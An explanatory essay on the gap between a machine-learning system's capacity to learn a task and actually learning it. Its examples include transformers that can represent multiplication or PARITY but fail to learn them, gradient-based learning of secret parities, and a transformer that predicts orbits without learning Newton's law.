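# Why the capacity to learn does not guarantee effective learning in AI systems

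## What it means for a system to be able to learn

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples of a task instead of relying on rules written by hand. Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are built this way. Such a system can have everything it needs to learn a task and still fail to learn it, learn something else that fits the same examples, or learn the task and later lose it. Early evidence comes from small neural networks that could represent a multiplication procedure but do not learn it in training. This matters for forecasts of self-improving AI, because a system has to actually learn to improve itself.

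Curve fitting is a simple example of the gap between being able to learn and learning effectively. Suppose a quantity equal to x is measured at x = 1, 2, and so on up to 10, and every measurement is exact except the sixth, which reads 6.1 instead of 6. A polynomial of degree nine has ten adjustable coefficients, and exactly one choice of them makes the curve pass through all ten points. But at x = 11, where the true value is 11, this curve gives 36.2, because the prediction multiplies the error of 0.1 by 252. If all ten measurements had independent errors of typical size 0.1, the prediction at x = 11 would typically be off by about 43.

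The family of curves includes the true line, which is the polynomial whose coefficient of x is 1 and whose other nine coefficients are 0. An ordinary straight-line fit to the same ten points, with only two numbers to adjust, gives 11.01.

### The parts of a learner

In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos describes a learner as a combination of a representation, an evaluation function and an optimization method. The representation fixes the set of rules the learner can arrive at, and no data can lead it to a rule outside that set. For the polynomial, the set is every curve of degree nine or less. For a neural network, it is every function the network computes under some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the network has learned.

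The evaluation function scores candidate rules using a feedback signal, which is any information about how well the learner did, such as a correct answer to compare with, a reward, or a pass or fail on a test. The optimization method searches the candidates for a rule that scores well. In a neural network, an update rule does this by changing the weights a little at a time.

A working system also needs data, which may come from a fixed collection or from the system's own actions, and somewhere to store what it learns. Training stores it in the weights. A language model can also learn a task from examples in its input text, called its context, without changing its weights, but this in-context learning is lost once the text is removed. An agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it) can save notes to a file and load them into its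 context next time. But later training can overwrite what the weights store, and a note helps only if the software retrieves it and the model acts on it.

Data alone never determine which rule is right. Domingos considers a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables, with a million examples to learn from. The answers for the other 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ inputs are missing from the training data, and without some further assumption, no method of predicting them does better than a coin flip. Every learner that generalizes, meaning that it does well on cases outside its training data, therefore has an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the same data. Even when the data contain no noise, a program that stores its positive examples and answers yes only to those gets every training example right and every new positive example wrong.

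### Training and gradient descent

The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent. The network starts with random weights and processes some examples, and a loss function turns its mistakes into a single number. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight takes a small step in the downhill direction, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. In symbols,

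w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∂C/∂w

where w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, C is the average loss over the training examples, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight shows how gradient descent works. Its rule is y = wx, its only training example is x = 2 with correct answer 6, and its loss is the squared error. At w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope of the loss is −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the first step moves the weight to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. The second moves the weight to 2.28 and reduces the loss to 2.07. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, which gives the correct answer. Large models use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from one random example or a small batch instead of the whole training set.

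Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. That is enough when there is one weight and one valley. But the loss of a large network can have many valleys and long flat stretches, and on a flat stretch the slope gives no direction to move in, even if far better weights exist elsewhere.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a system can learn a task may mean that some setting of its weights would let it do the task, that it has a mechanism for changing its weights, notes or code, or that it has learned something comparable before and so will probably learn this too. Any of these can be true of a system that has not learned the task. A system has learned the task if its current weights, context or notes enable it to do the task, which can be checked by testing it on new cases.

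Theorists call the existence of suitable weights expressivity, and there is good evidence that it does not guarantee learning. The standard example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Transformers, the network design behind current language models, can represent this function but fail to learn it in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) recounts this failure and explains it using sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer for a given string. The paper proves that an idealized transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that, on long enough inputs, has many strings of low sensitivity. PARITY has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The weights that compute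 it therefore fill a region of zero volume, which a random starting point will almost surely miss.

A system that starts outside a region may still reach it during training, and Kövér and colleagues call their volume argument an initial step toward connecting sensitivity with what optimization can find. In their experiments, however, the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

The same work also shows that a system's success on one task can be a poor guide to how it will do on a similar one. Transformers reliably learn MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. MAJORITY and PARITY both depend only on how many ones and zeros the string contains, so someone who had watched a transformer learn MAJORITY could reasonably but wrongly have expected it to learn PARITY just as reliably.

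Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, point out that expressivity does not ensure trainability. They prove that, for suitable architectures, gradient descent will with high probability drive the training loss to its minimum if the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. They also trained an 18-layer image network with about 11 million weights on 50,000 images of random noise with random labels. It reached 100% accuracy on those training examples, just as it did on real image collections, although random labels contain no rule that could carry over to new images.

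Much of the transformer theory literature concerns expressivity (whether some setting of the weights computes a function) rather than learnability (whether training finds such weights), according to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) names linking formal results to the behavior of trained models as a central challenge. The gap between expressing a function and learning it extends beyond PARITY. Transformers can easily express functions that chain several steps, each feeding the next, but these functions have repeatedly proved hard to learn by gradient methods, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports. The same paper cautions that most proofs of hardness, with the exception of recent results on full parity, show only that some worst-case function in a class is hard to learn, which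 leaves open how hard a particular function is.

A system has the capacity to learn a task if some setting of its weights, memory or code would let it do the task, and if it has a mechanism for changing them. It learns effectively if the experience it actually gets leads to a lasting improvement that carries over to new cases.

### Measuring capacity and dividing up the error

In statistical learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how much a family of yes-or-no rules can represent. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points yes or no, some rule in the family produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Intervals on a line, with yes inside and no outside, have VC dimension 2 because an interval can contain both of two points, either one or neither, but cannot contain the outer two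 of three points without the middle one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that the VC dimension is finite if and only if some learner can reach any desired accuracy with any desired confidence, using a number of examples that does not depend on how the examples are distributed. For intervals, their formula shows that about 1,120 examples are enough for at most 10% error with 95% confidence. This notion of learnability ignores computing time, and efficient learning also requires a fast procedure for finding a rule consistent with the data.

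VC dimension describes a whole family of functions, and a trained model is one member of that family. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the quadratic family ax² + bx + c, which includes a straight line when a = 0. The paper cites several studies in which trained deep networks compute functions that may be much simpler than their architecture allows.

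A learner can fall short of the best possible rule for different reasons, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the shortfall accordingly. Write E(f) for the expected error of a rule f on new cases. Let f\* be the best rule of any kind, g the best rule within the learner's family, h the rule in the family that fits the training examples best, and k the rule that training actually returns. Then, averaged over possible training sets,

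E(k) − E(f\*) = [E(g) − E(f\*)] + [E(h) − E(g)] + [E(k) − E(h)]

The brackets hold, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error.

| Error | Where it comes from | What usually shrinks it | In the ten-number curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The family contains no rule as good as the best one | A larger family | Zero, since the family contains the true line |
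| Estimation | A limited sample favors the wrong member of the family | More examples, or a smaller family | All of the excess error |
| Optimization | Training stops short of the best fit | A more exact search, at the cost of computing time | Zero, since the curve fits exactly |

A larger family lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error. Domingos gives an example using data with 64 yes-or-no features, generated by a set of if-then rules. A learner that searches for if-then rules had the right kind of rule in its family, while naive Bayes, a simple method whose assumptions were false for these data, did not. With up to 1,000 examples, naive Bayes still did better than the rule learner.

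Large networks do learn, even though this trade-off seems to imply that some architectures in use cannot. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) stresses that the trade-off does not prove learning is impossible for them. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to whether a network can learn when the update rule favors some well-fitting parameter settings over others.

Optimization error is the least understood of the three for neural networks. Bottou and Bousquet found that when computing time is the bottleneck, stochastic gradient descent generalizes best even though it is among the worst methods for reaching the exact minimum, because a rough search leaves time for more examples. But their analysis of the algorithms assumed a loss with a single minimum, so it does not cover a search that gets stuck before reaching the best solution. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao,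 Wu and colleagues, 2026) still organizes the theory around the same three errors, and two of the three approaches it reviews assume the optimization error is zero. The third controls all three errors, for networks with a special parallel structure and a constrained form of gradient descent. If transformers fail to learn PARITY because training cannot reach the right weights, the failure is an optimization error, which much of the theory assumes to be zero.

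The split also relies on the assumption that examples come independently from one unchanging source. This assumption fails when a system influences its own data. An agent sees the results only of the actions it took, so without exploration (trying actions it does not already favor) it may never see the example it needs. A model that trains on its own outputs can feed its mistakes back into its training data.

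The split also leaves out time, because it describes only one rule at the end of one training run. It has no term for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. If the task changes, the best rule changes with it, and the network's performance then depends heavily on its plasticity, its remaining ability to learn something new.

### What to ask of each case

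To show that a system was able to learn something but did not, one needs evidence both that it had the ability and that it failed to learn. Four questions cover this evidence.

- What shows that the capacity was there? An explicit setting of the weights that does the task is the best evidence, as with the true line inside the polynomial family. Another training run of the same network that succeeds is nearly as good. The sheer size of a model is weak evidence.
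- What did the system learn in practice? Its score on the training examples cannot answer this, so the answer has to come from new cases, or from looking inside the system.
- What change made learning work? Ideally it is a single change with everything else held fixed. For the curve, it was cutting the adjustable numbers from ten to two. A change that also supplies the missing ability from outside proves much less.
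- Which rival explanation remains? When training fails, the model may be too small, or, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) suggests, its size may be fine and the loss landscape too rugged for gradient descent. Too few examples or a badly chosen learning rate can produce the same disappointing score. For the curve, arithmetic excludes every rival. For a large network, some usually survive.

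## A small transformer that can multiply but does not learn to

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two copies of a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. Each copy had two layers and four attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. Both trained from scratch on the same 80,800 problems. After training, one got every test problem right, while the other got about 1% right.

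The copy that failed was trained only on questions and answers, while the training text for the copy that succeeded also included worked steps at first. For 12 × 34, these steps would be 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30), and the running sum of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens (short units of text) from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. Deng and colleagues had developed this method, called implicit chain of thought, in earlier work.

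After 13 passes, the copy trained this way scored 100% on 1,000 new problems with no working in its input or output, so the architecture can do the task. The other copy could have held the same weights, but 60 passes of training did not find them. A larger model with 12 layers and eight heads also stayed at about 1% accuracy. Overfitting cannot explain the small copy's failure, because it got only about 1% of its own training problems right. In the three-way split of error, this is an optimization error.

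### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. Long multiplication then finds each digit cₖ of the answer in three steps:

sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = the last digit of tₖ, and rₖ = tₖ divided by 10, rounded down

Here rₖ is the carry into the next position, and the first carry is 0. The running total tₖ determines both the digit and the carry. The calculation for 347 × 268 goes as follows.

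| k | One-digit products | sₖ | Carry in | tₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×8 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 7×6 + 4×8 | 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 7×2 + 4×6 + 3×8 | 62 | 7 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×2 + 3×6 | 26 | 6 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3×2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The answer is 92,996. Its middle digit depends on three products directly and on three more through the carry. Together, these products involve all six digits of the question. Replacing 347 with 348 changes every digit of the answer except the first, giving 93,264. With four-digit factors, the digit at k = 3 depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry.

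The outer digits are easier. The units digit depends only on a₀ and b₀. The leading digit can depend on every digit of the question, but the first digits of the two factors usually narrow it down to a few values. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that the outermost digits were also the fastest to learn when five-digit numbers were multiplied by a single digit, because the units digit needs no carry and the leading digit is just the carry from the previous column.

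### Where training stalls

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss and the size of the gradient separately for each digit of the answer. In the copy that failed, the loss on the units, tens and leading digits fell to near zero almost immediately. The gradients for those digits then shrank, since there was little left to correct. The hundreds digit followed later. The loss on the remaining four digits, c₃ to c₆, never became low.

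By that stage the gradient came only from these four digits, yet their loss stayed flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. The copy had learned something about the middle digits. It got 81% of individual digits right, so even if it never missed the other four, it got about 62% of the middle digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

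To see what the failed copy lacked, the researchers changed one digit of a question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In that copy, some input digits had too little effect on the middle of the answer. The researchers also tried to estimate the running total tₖ from each copy's internal activations with a linear formula, which worked much better for the copy that succeeded.

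The successful copy divided the work between its two layers. Each head in the first layer attended to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stored information about their product at some position in the text. Heads in the second layer then retrieved the stored products needed to compute each digit of the answer. This copy also represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other. The failed copy had no obvious pattern of this kind.

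A network whose loss has stopped falling may still learn later. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer that learned multiplication modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing by 113. It memorized its training examples within about 500 passes but did badly on new ones until somewhere between 9,000 and 14,000 passes, when it suddenly began to get nearly all of them right. Bai and colleagues stopped far earlier, so the failed copy might have learned with more training. But unlike the modular network, it had not already fitted its training examples. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), increasing training from 5,000 to 100,000 steps left accuracy on a mix of arithmetic tasks at about 55%.

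### Adding the running total to the loss

If the failed copy lacked the running total, then training it to compute that total should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × error in predicting tₖ

The number λ sets the weight of the second term, which is the average squared error of two small linear readouts attached to attention heads in the second layer. These readouts predicted tₖ at each of the eight digits. With the second term added, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without any worked steps in its training text. It again learned the two lowest digits and the leading digit first, then the remaining digits from the outside in, ending with c₅.

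This is strong evidence that the missing running total held training back. The model does not receive tₖ when it answers a question, so it must compute the total itself. But the repair works only because the researchers already knew how to multiply and could tell the model which intermediate quantity to compute. They acknowledge that the repair is specific to this task and only speculate that more general versions exist.

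### Does the difficulty come from the layout?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, in which a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of text and processing it in a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighboring digits.

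Wei arranged binary multiplication on a grid whose cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally toward the first column, which adds them up, passes carries to the next row, and ends up holding the answer. Each cell's next value depends only on the cells around it, so the whole multiplication can be done by applying one small rule to every cell at each step.

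A network with 321 weights learned this rule in about 15 seconds. Wei trained it on random intermediate grids from problems with numbers of 2 to 6 bits, with each grid paired with the correct next one. Wei then applied the learned rule repeatedly until the grid stopped changing. This gave the right answer on every problem tested, up to numbers of 4,096 bits, although the test had only 50 problems for each length above 16 bits. Five other networks, including three transformers with 6,625 weights each, also learned to predict a single step perfectly, but they failed on numbers longer than those in training when Wei applied their learned steps repeatedly.

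These experiments show that a network can multiply without combining distant digits in a single step, but not that a better layout is enough to make multiplication learnable. The grid already contains every one-digit product, so the network never had to learn which digits to pair, and in training it saw the correct result of every step. Transformers given the same grid and help still failed. The experiments also covered only binary numbers, and Wei notes that decimal carries may need a more elaborate encoding.

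Distant digits still affect one another in Wei's system, but only over many steps. Multiplying two 4,096-bit numbers took 4,106 steps, whereas the transformer that Bai and colleagues trained had two layers to find each digit. Wei's reply therefore gives a good reason why the task is hard for a transformer. It does not explain why one copy of that transformer learned to multiply and the other did not, since both had the same architecture and the same layout of question and answer.

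Layout and training methods can also help transformers learn to multiply. Wei cites Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining several changes, such as writing the answer backward and training on shorter problems first.

### Programs that training does not find

We know that suitable weights for multiplication exist because one training run found them. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) uses a more direct method, neural compilation, which translates an algorithm into weights without training. It applies this method to graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between nodes. The compiled Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths, fits in about 500 weights. Each node stores four numbers: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path, and its own label.

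They compared compiled networks with networks trained in the usual way on graphs of up to 16 nodes, then tested the trained ones on larger graphs. Bellman–Ford averaged 87% on the larger graphs, and breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, averaged 95%. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, averaged 12%, though it reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training. Even networks that scored well often did not follow the intended algorithm internally.

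Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training finds algorithms more easily when many of their steps can run in parallel, as in breadth-first search. To check whether depth-first search did badly only because its worked steps are longer and more complicated, they stretched breadth-first search's steps into a long sequence and simplified depth-first search's steps. Breadth-first search still scored 93%, and depth-first search still scored 12%.

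The evidence for a gap between capacity and learning is weaker for depth-first search than for the other two algorithms, because the compiled programs are for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford. Those programs also rely on small additions to the standard network. When the researchers continued training from the correct compiled weights, the weights sometimes drifted away from the solution, depending on the order of the training data.

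### Parity and uninformative gradients

A harder version of the PARITY task counts only the 1s in a secret subset of the positions. The learner sees random strings with the correct answers and has to work out the rule. For strings of d bits, there are 2ᵈ possible subsets, each giving a different rule.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer on this task. They proved that for each possible rule, some setting of the network's weights computes it. But the network's accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing.

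Their explanation is that the gradient hardly depends on which subset is the secret one. At any setting w of the weights, they compare the gradient for each possible target with the average gradient over all targets. The mean squared difference satisfies

Var(w) ≤ G(w)² / 2ᵈ

where G(w)² is an upper limit on the mean squared size of the slope of the network's output with respect to its weights.

The reason is easiest to see with the squared loss and with each answer written as +1 or −1. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so their correlation is zero. The gradient of the loss has one part that is the same for every target and another that measures how strongly the target correlates with the slope of the output. Since the rules are uncorrelated with one another, the slope cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all 2ᵈ rules add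 up to at most G², so they average at most G²/2ᵈ.

With 30 bits there are 1,073,741,824 possible rules, so the part of the gradient that identifies the target is typically no larger than G/32,768. A gradient estimated from B random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√B. To reduce the error to the size of that part, a single update would need about a billion examples, as many as there are 30-bit strings.

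The bound holds for every architecture and depends on the network only through G, so making the network wider or deeper does not avoid it. Unlike a learner that never earns a reward, this one gets feedback on every example, but the average of that feedback contains almost no information about the target.

The bound concerns a subset chosen at random, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the difficulty disappears if the subset is known in advance. They note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of a whole string, so the bound does not explain why transformers fail on that task. The bound also does not prove that every form of gradient descent fails on secret subsets. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the rule from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

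The examples contain enough information to identify the rule. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, can find the secret subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Ordinary training averages gradients over many examples and loses this information.

### How intermediate steps help

Suppose the secret subset contains 16 of 32 bits. There are about 601 million such subsets, and the learner must find the right one from the final answer alone. Intermediate answers divide this search into smaller ones. The first intermediate answers each give the parity of two secret bits, the next each combine two of those results, and so on up to the full parity. For each of the first answers, the learner only has to find the right pair among 496, so the bound on the useful part of the gradient is about a million times looser.

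*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) tested this with a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model. The transformer learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate answers, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than 2 million training steps. The paper also proves that, with enough intermediate answers, a simple recurrent network can learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed does not grow exponentially with the length of the input.

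The gradient then identifies the right bits because it is largest for the weights that connect each step to the two values it needs. Kim and Suzuki (2024) showed this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* by calculating the gradient for a simplified one-layer transformer. With enough examples and a suitable learning rate, that transformer learns the task in a single update.

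In the experiments on 64-bit strings with 32 secret bits, a model trained only on final answers stalled almost at once, and adding layers did not help. Training on the intermediate answers worked if the model received the correct earlier results at each step. If it had to use its own earlier results, its mistakes built up and it never learned the final answer, unless a filter held back later steps until the earlier ones were working.

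After learning with written steps, a model can also learn to do without them, as in the multiplication experiment. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a transformer trained on 20-bit strings with nine secret bits. As the written steps were removed one by one, its attention increasingly concentrated on the secret bits. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a proof for a modified transformer and reports an experiment on 30-bit strings with 16 secret bits.

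Multiplication is a single known function, so the parity bound does not apply to it directly, and the middle digits continued to produce gradients after training stalled. The two cases share a remedy, which suggests that they fail for related reasons, but nobody has shown that the gradients in the multiplication experiment were uninformative in the same sense. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did find a similar effect in a task without a secret subset. Their networks saw images of sloping lines and had to say whether the number sloping one way was odd or even. Training only on the final answer worked with one or two images but failed with three, whereas adding the slope of each line as a training target worked quickly.

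Intermediate steps help only if they are easy to learn. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, a transformer trained in stages reached only 4% accuracy on division when the worked steps required it to estimate multi-digit quantities. When the steps went digit by digit, accuracy reached between 56% and 60% with less than a third of the training. Saldyt and Kambhampati's graph networks did slightly better on all three algorithms without worked steps than with them.

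Someone must also supply the intermediate answers. For parity, Wies and colleagues used a number of them proportional to the length of the string, and they leave open whether a small fixed number would give a similar advantage.

### Do larger models solve the problem?

Larger networks might learn the task. The 12-layer model's failure is evidence against this, but that model is still small. Bai and colleagues also cite work by Yang and colleagues in which a model with 2 billion weights reached 95% after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). They present this as another plateau, but 95% is far above 1%. The result comes from a separate project, so it does not isolate the effect of size, but it shows that the failure at 12 layers is not a general limit on transformers.

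Large language models also struggle with longer multiplications. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models tested solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any reasoning, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication this way. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy falling quickly as the numbers get longer, with particular trouble in the middle digits.

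Scale therefore lets a model multiply longer numbers unaided, but it has not removed the difficulty. A model can avoid the problem by writing out the steps or running a calculator, but this doesn't change what its weights can do alone. Scale is less promising for secret parities, because each extra bit halves the bound on the squared signal. Going from 30 bits to 60 makes that bound about a billion times smaller, unless the network's G grows to compensate.

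## A model that predicts orbits without learning gravity

A network can do very well on its training task, even on new cases, without learning the rule that produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict where planets would go next, which it did almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

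The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The researchers recorded the positions at regular intervals and turned them into tokens by dividing each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins. Each axis covered 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each bin was about 2 million kilometers wide. The transformer had 109 million weights and went through the data 25 times.

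The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating each planet's last position.

### Testing for Newton's law

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r:

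F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The training data contained only positions, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces. They reasoned that a model that already relied on Newton's law should need only a few examples to do this.

For the eight planets of our solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points along each orbit. The model predicted the force poorly at the other points. A simple comparison method did well with the same examples. It was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it based each prediction on the two most similar cases with known forces.

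In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems. They then took five samples of its predictions and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit each sample.

| Sample | Formula that best fit the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
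| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of the comparison method's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it did not learn Newton's law. All five samples came from one model's predictions on the same test systems, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits those predictions well. The search for formulas was also limited to a few operations, including sines and cosines, which helps explain why the formulas look strange.

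In another test, which did not depend on forces, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each of 100 small datasets. Each dataset was based on a different simple function of the planets' true state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the model had organized orbits by their state, orbits with similar states should have received similar predictions. Instead, they often received different predictions, while orbits with very different states received similar ones.

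These tests measure what the model learned and don't establish a limit on what a transformer could learn. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the study examined whether AI has so far moved from prediction to understanding the underlying system, not whether it can.

### Two rules for the same orbits

Before Newton, Kepler had already found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. This is enough to predict an orbit: fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it. Newton's laws give another way, which needs only the last two positions and the pull of the star. If x(t) is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and Δt is a short interval, then

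x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) − GM(Δt)² · x(t)/r³

Suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). The formula puts it next at (0.9799, 0.1987), while continuing around the circle puts it at (0.9801, 0.1987). A loss that depends only on positions barely distinguishes the two methods, and the difference shrinks as the interval gets shorter. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which finds a planet's place on its ellipse without calculating a force.

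The force also depends on the planet's mass, which a learner can't work out from positions. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star is almost the same whatever the planet's mass. To allow for this, the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit in the solar system test and supplied the force at two moments of each test orbit in the larger test, so that only the distance still varied.

Since the data fit both methods, the model's inductive bias decides which one it learns. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing how many past positions a transformer could use. They used simpler data, with one planet per system and the same mass for every star, and gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet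 fell into its star or flew away.

They then tried to read physical quantities from each model's internal activations with a linear formula. In a model that saw 100 past positions, this recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. In a model that saw only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse, which showed that the short context had led the transformer to calculate forces.

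This change gave the model no new ability. A transformer that receives 100 positions could in principle ignore all but the last two, so the longer context allows Newton's method as well as Kepler's. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not favor Newton's method.

As with the multiplication repair, the researchers had to already know the answer to choose the right change. They chose a context of two because Newton's law needs two positions to predict the next one. Their choice also depended on every star having the same mass. Star masses varied tenfold in the data that Vafa and colleagues used, and two positions are not enough if the star's mass is unknown.

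### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert published in the 1990s, is a general form of Domingos's point about inputs missing from the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out several versions. In the simplest, there is a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and every way of labeling the whole set is equally likely. Then for every learning algorithm, and every training sample that leaves out at least one input,

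expected error on the inputs outside the sample = 1/2

Their example is a person who predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, bright and smelly. These three features give eight kinds of bowl, and the person has tried six. The other two can be tasty or not in four combinations. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one combination, exactly one is right in two combinations, and both are wrong in the last. The average error over the four combinations is therefore 1/2, even for someone who always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

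The theorem establishes that no algorithm can learn well from data alone in every possible world. It does not show that learning is hopeless, because its conclusion depends on treating all labelings as equally likely. Under that assumption, each unseen label is a coin flip, independent of the labels already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

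Most of those possible worlds have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of zeros and ones, whatever their length, can be shortened by more than ten digits, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets, however, can be compressed greatly, and that neural networks are biased toward rules with short descriptions. A learner with this bias can do much better than chance on data that follow simple rules. But the bias does not always determine which rule it learns, since an orbit has a short description both as an ellipse and as the result of a force.

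### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit random labels, as Kawaguchi and Huang's network later did. Networks of the same design generalize well when trained on correct labels. They can represent the same set of rules in both cases, so capacity alone cannot explain why they generalize.

Classical learning theory offers guarantees based on capacity measures such as the VC dimension, but these are too weak to be useful for large networks. Researchers have since tried to explain why these networks generalize by studying which rule training selects from the many that fit the data.

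Researchers still disagree about how much this explains. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that decades-old frameworks can account for much of the behavior, and that even simple linear models can fit their training data perfectly and still generalize. On this view, a learner can choose from a very large family of rules as long as it has a mild preference for some of them.

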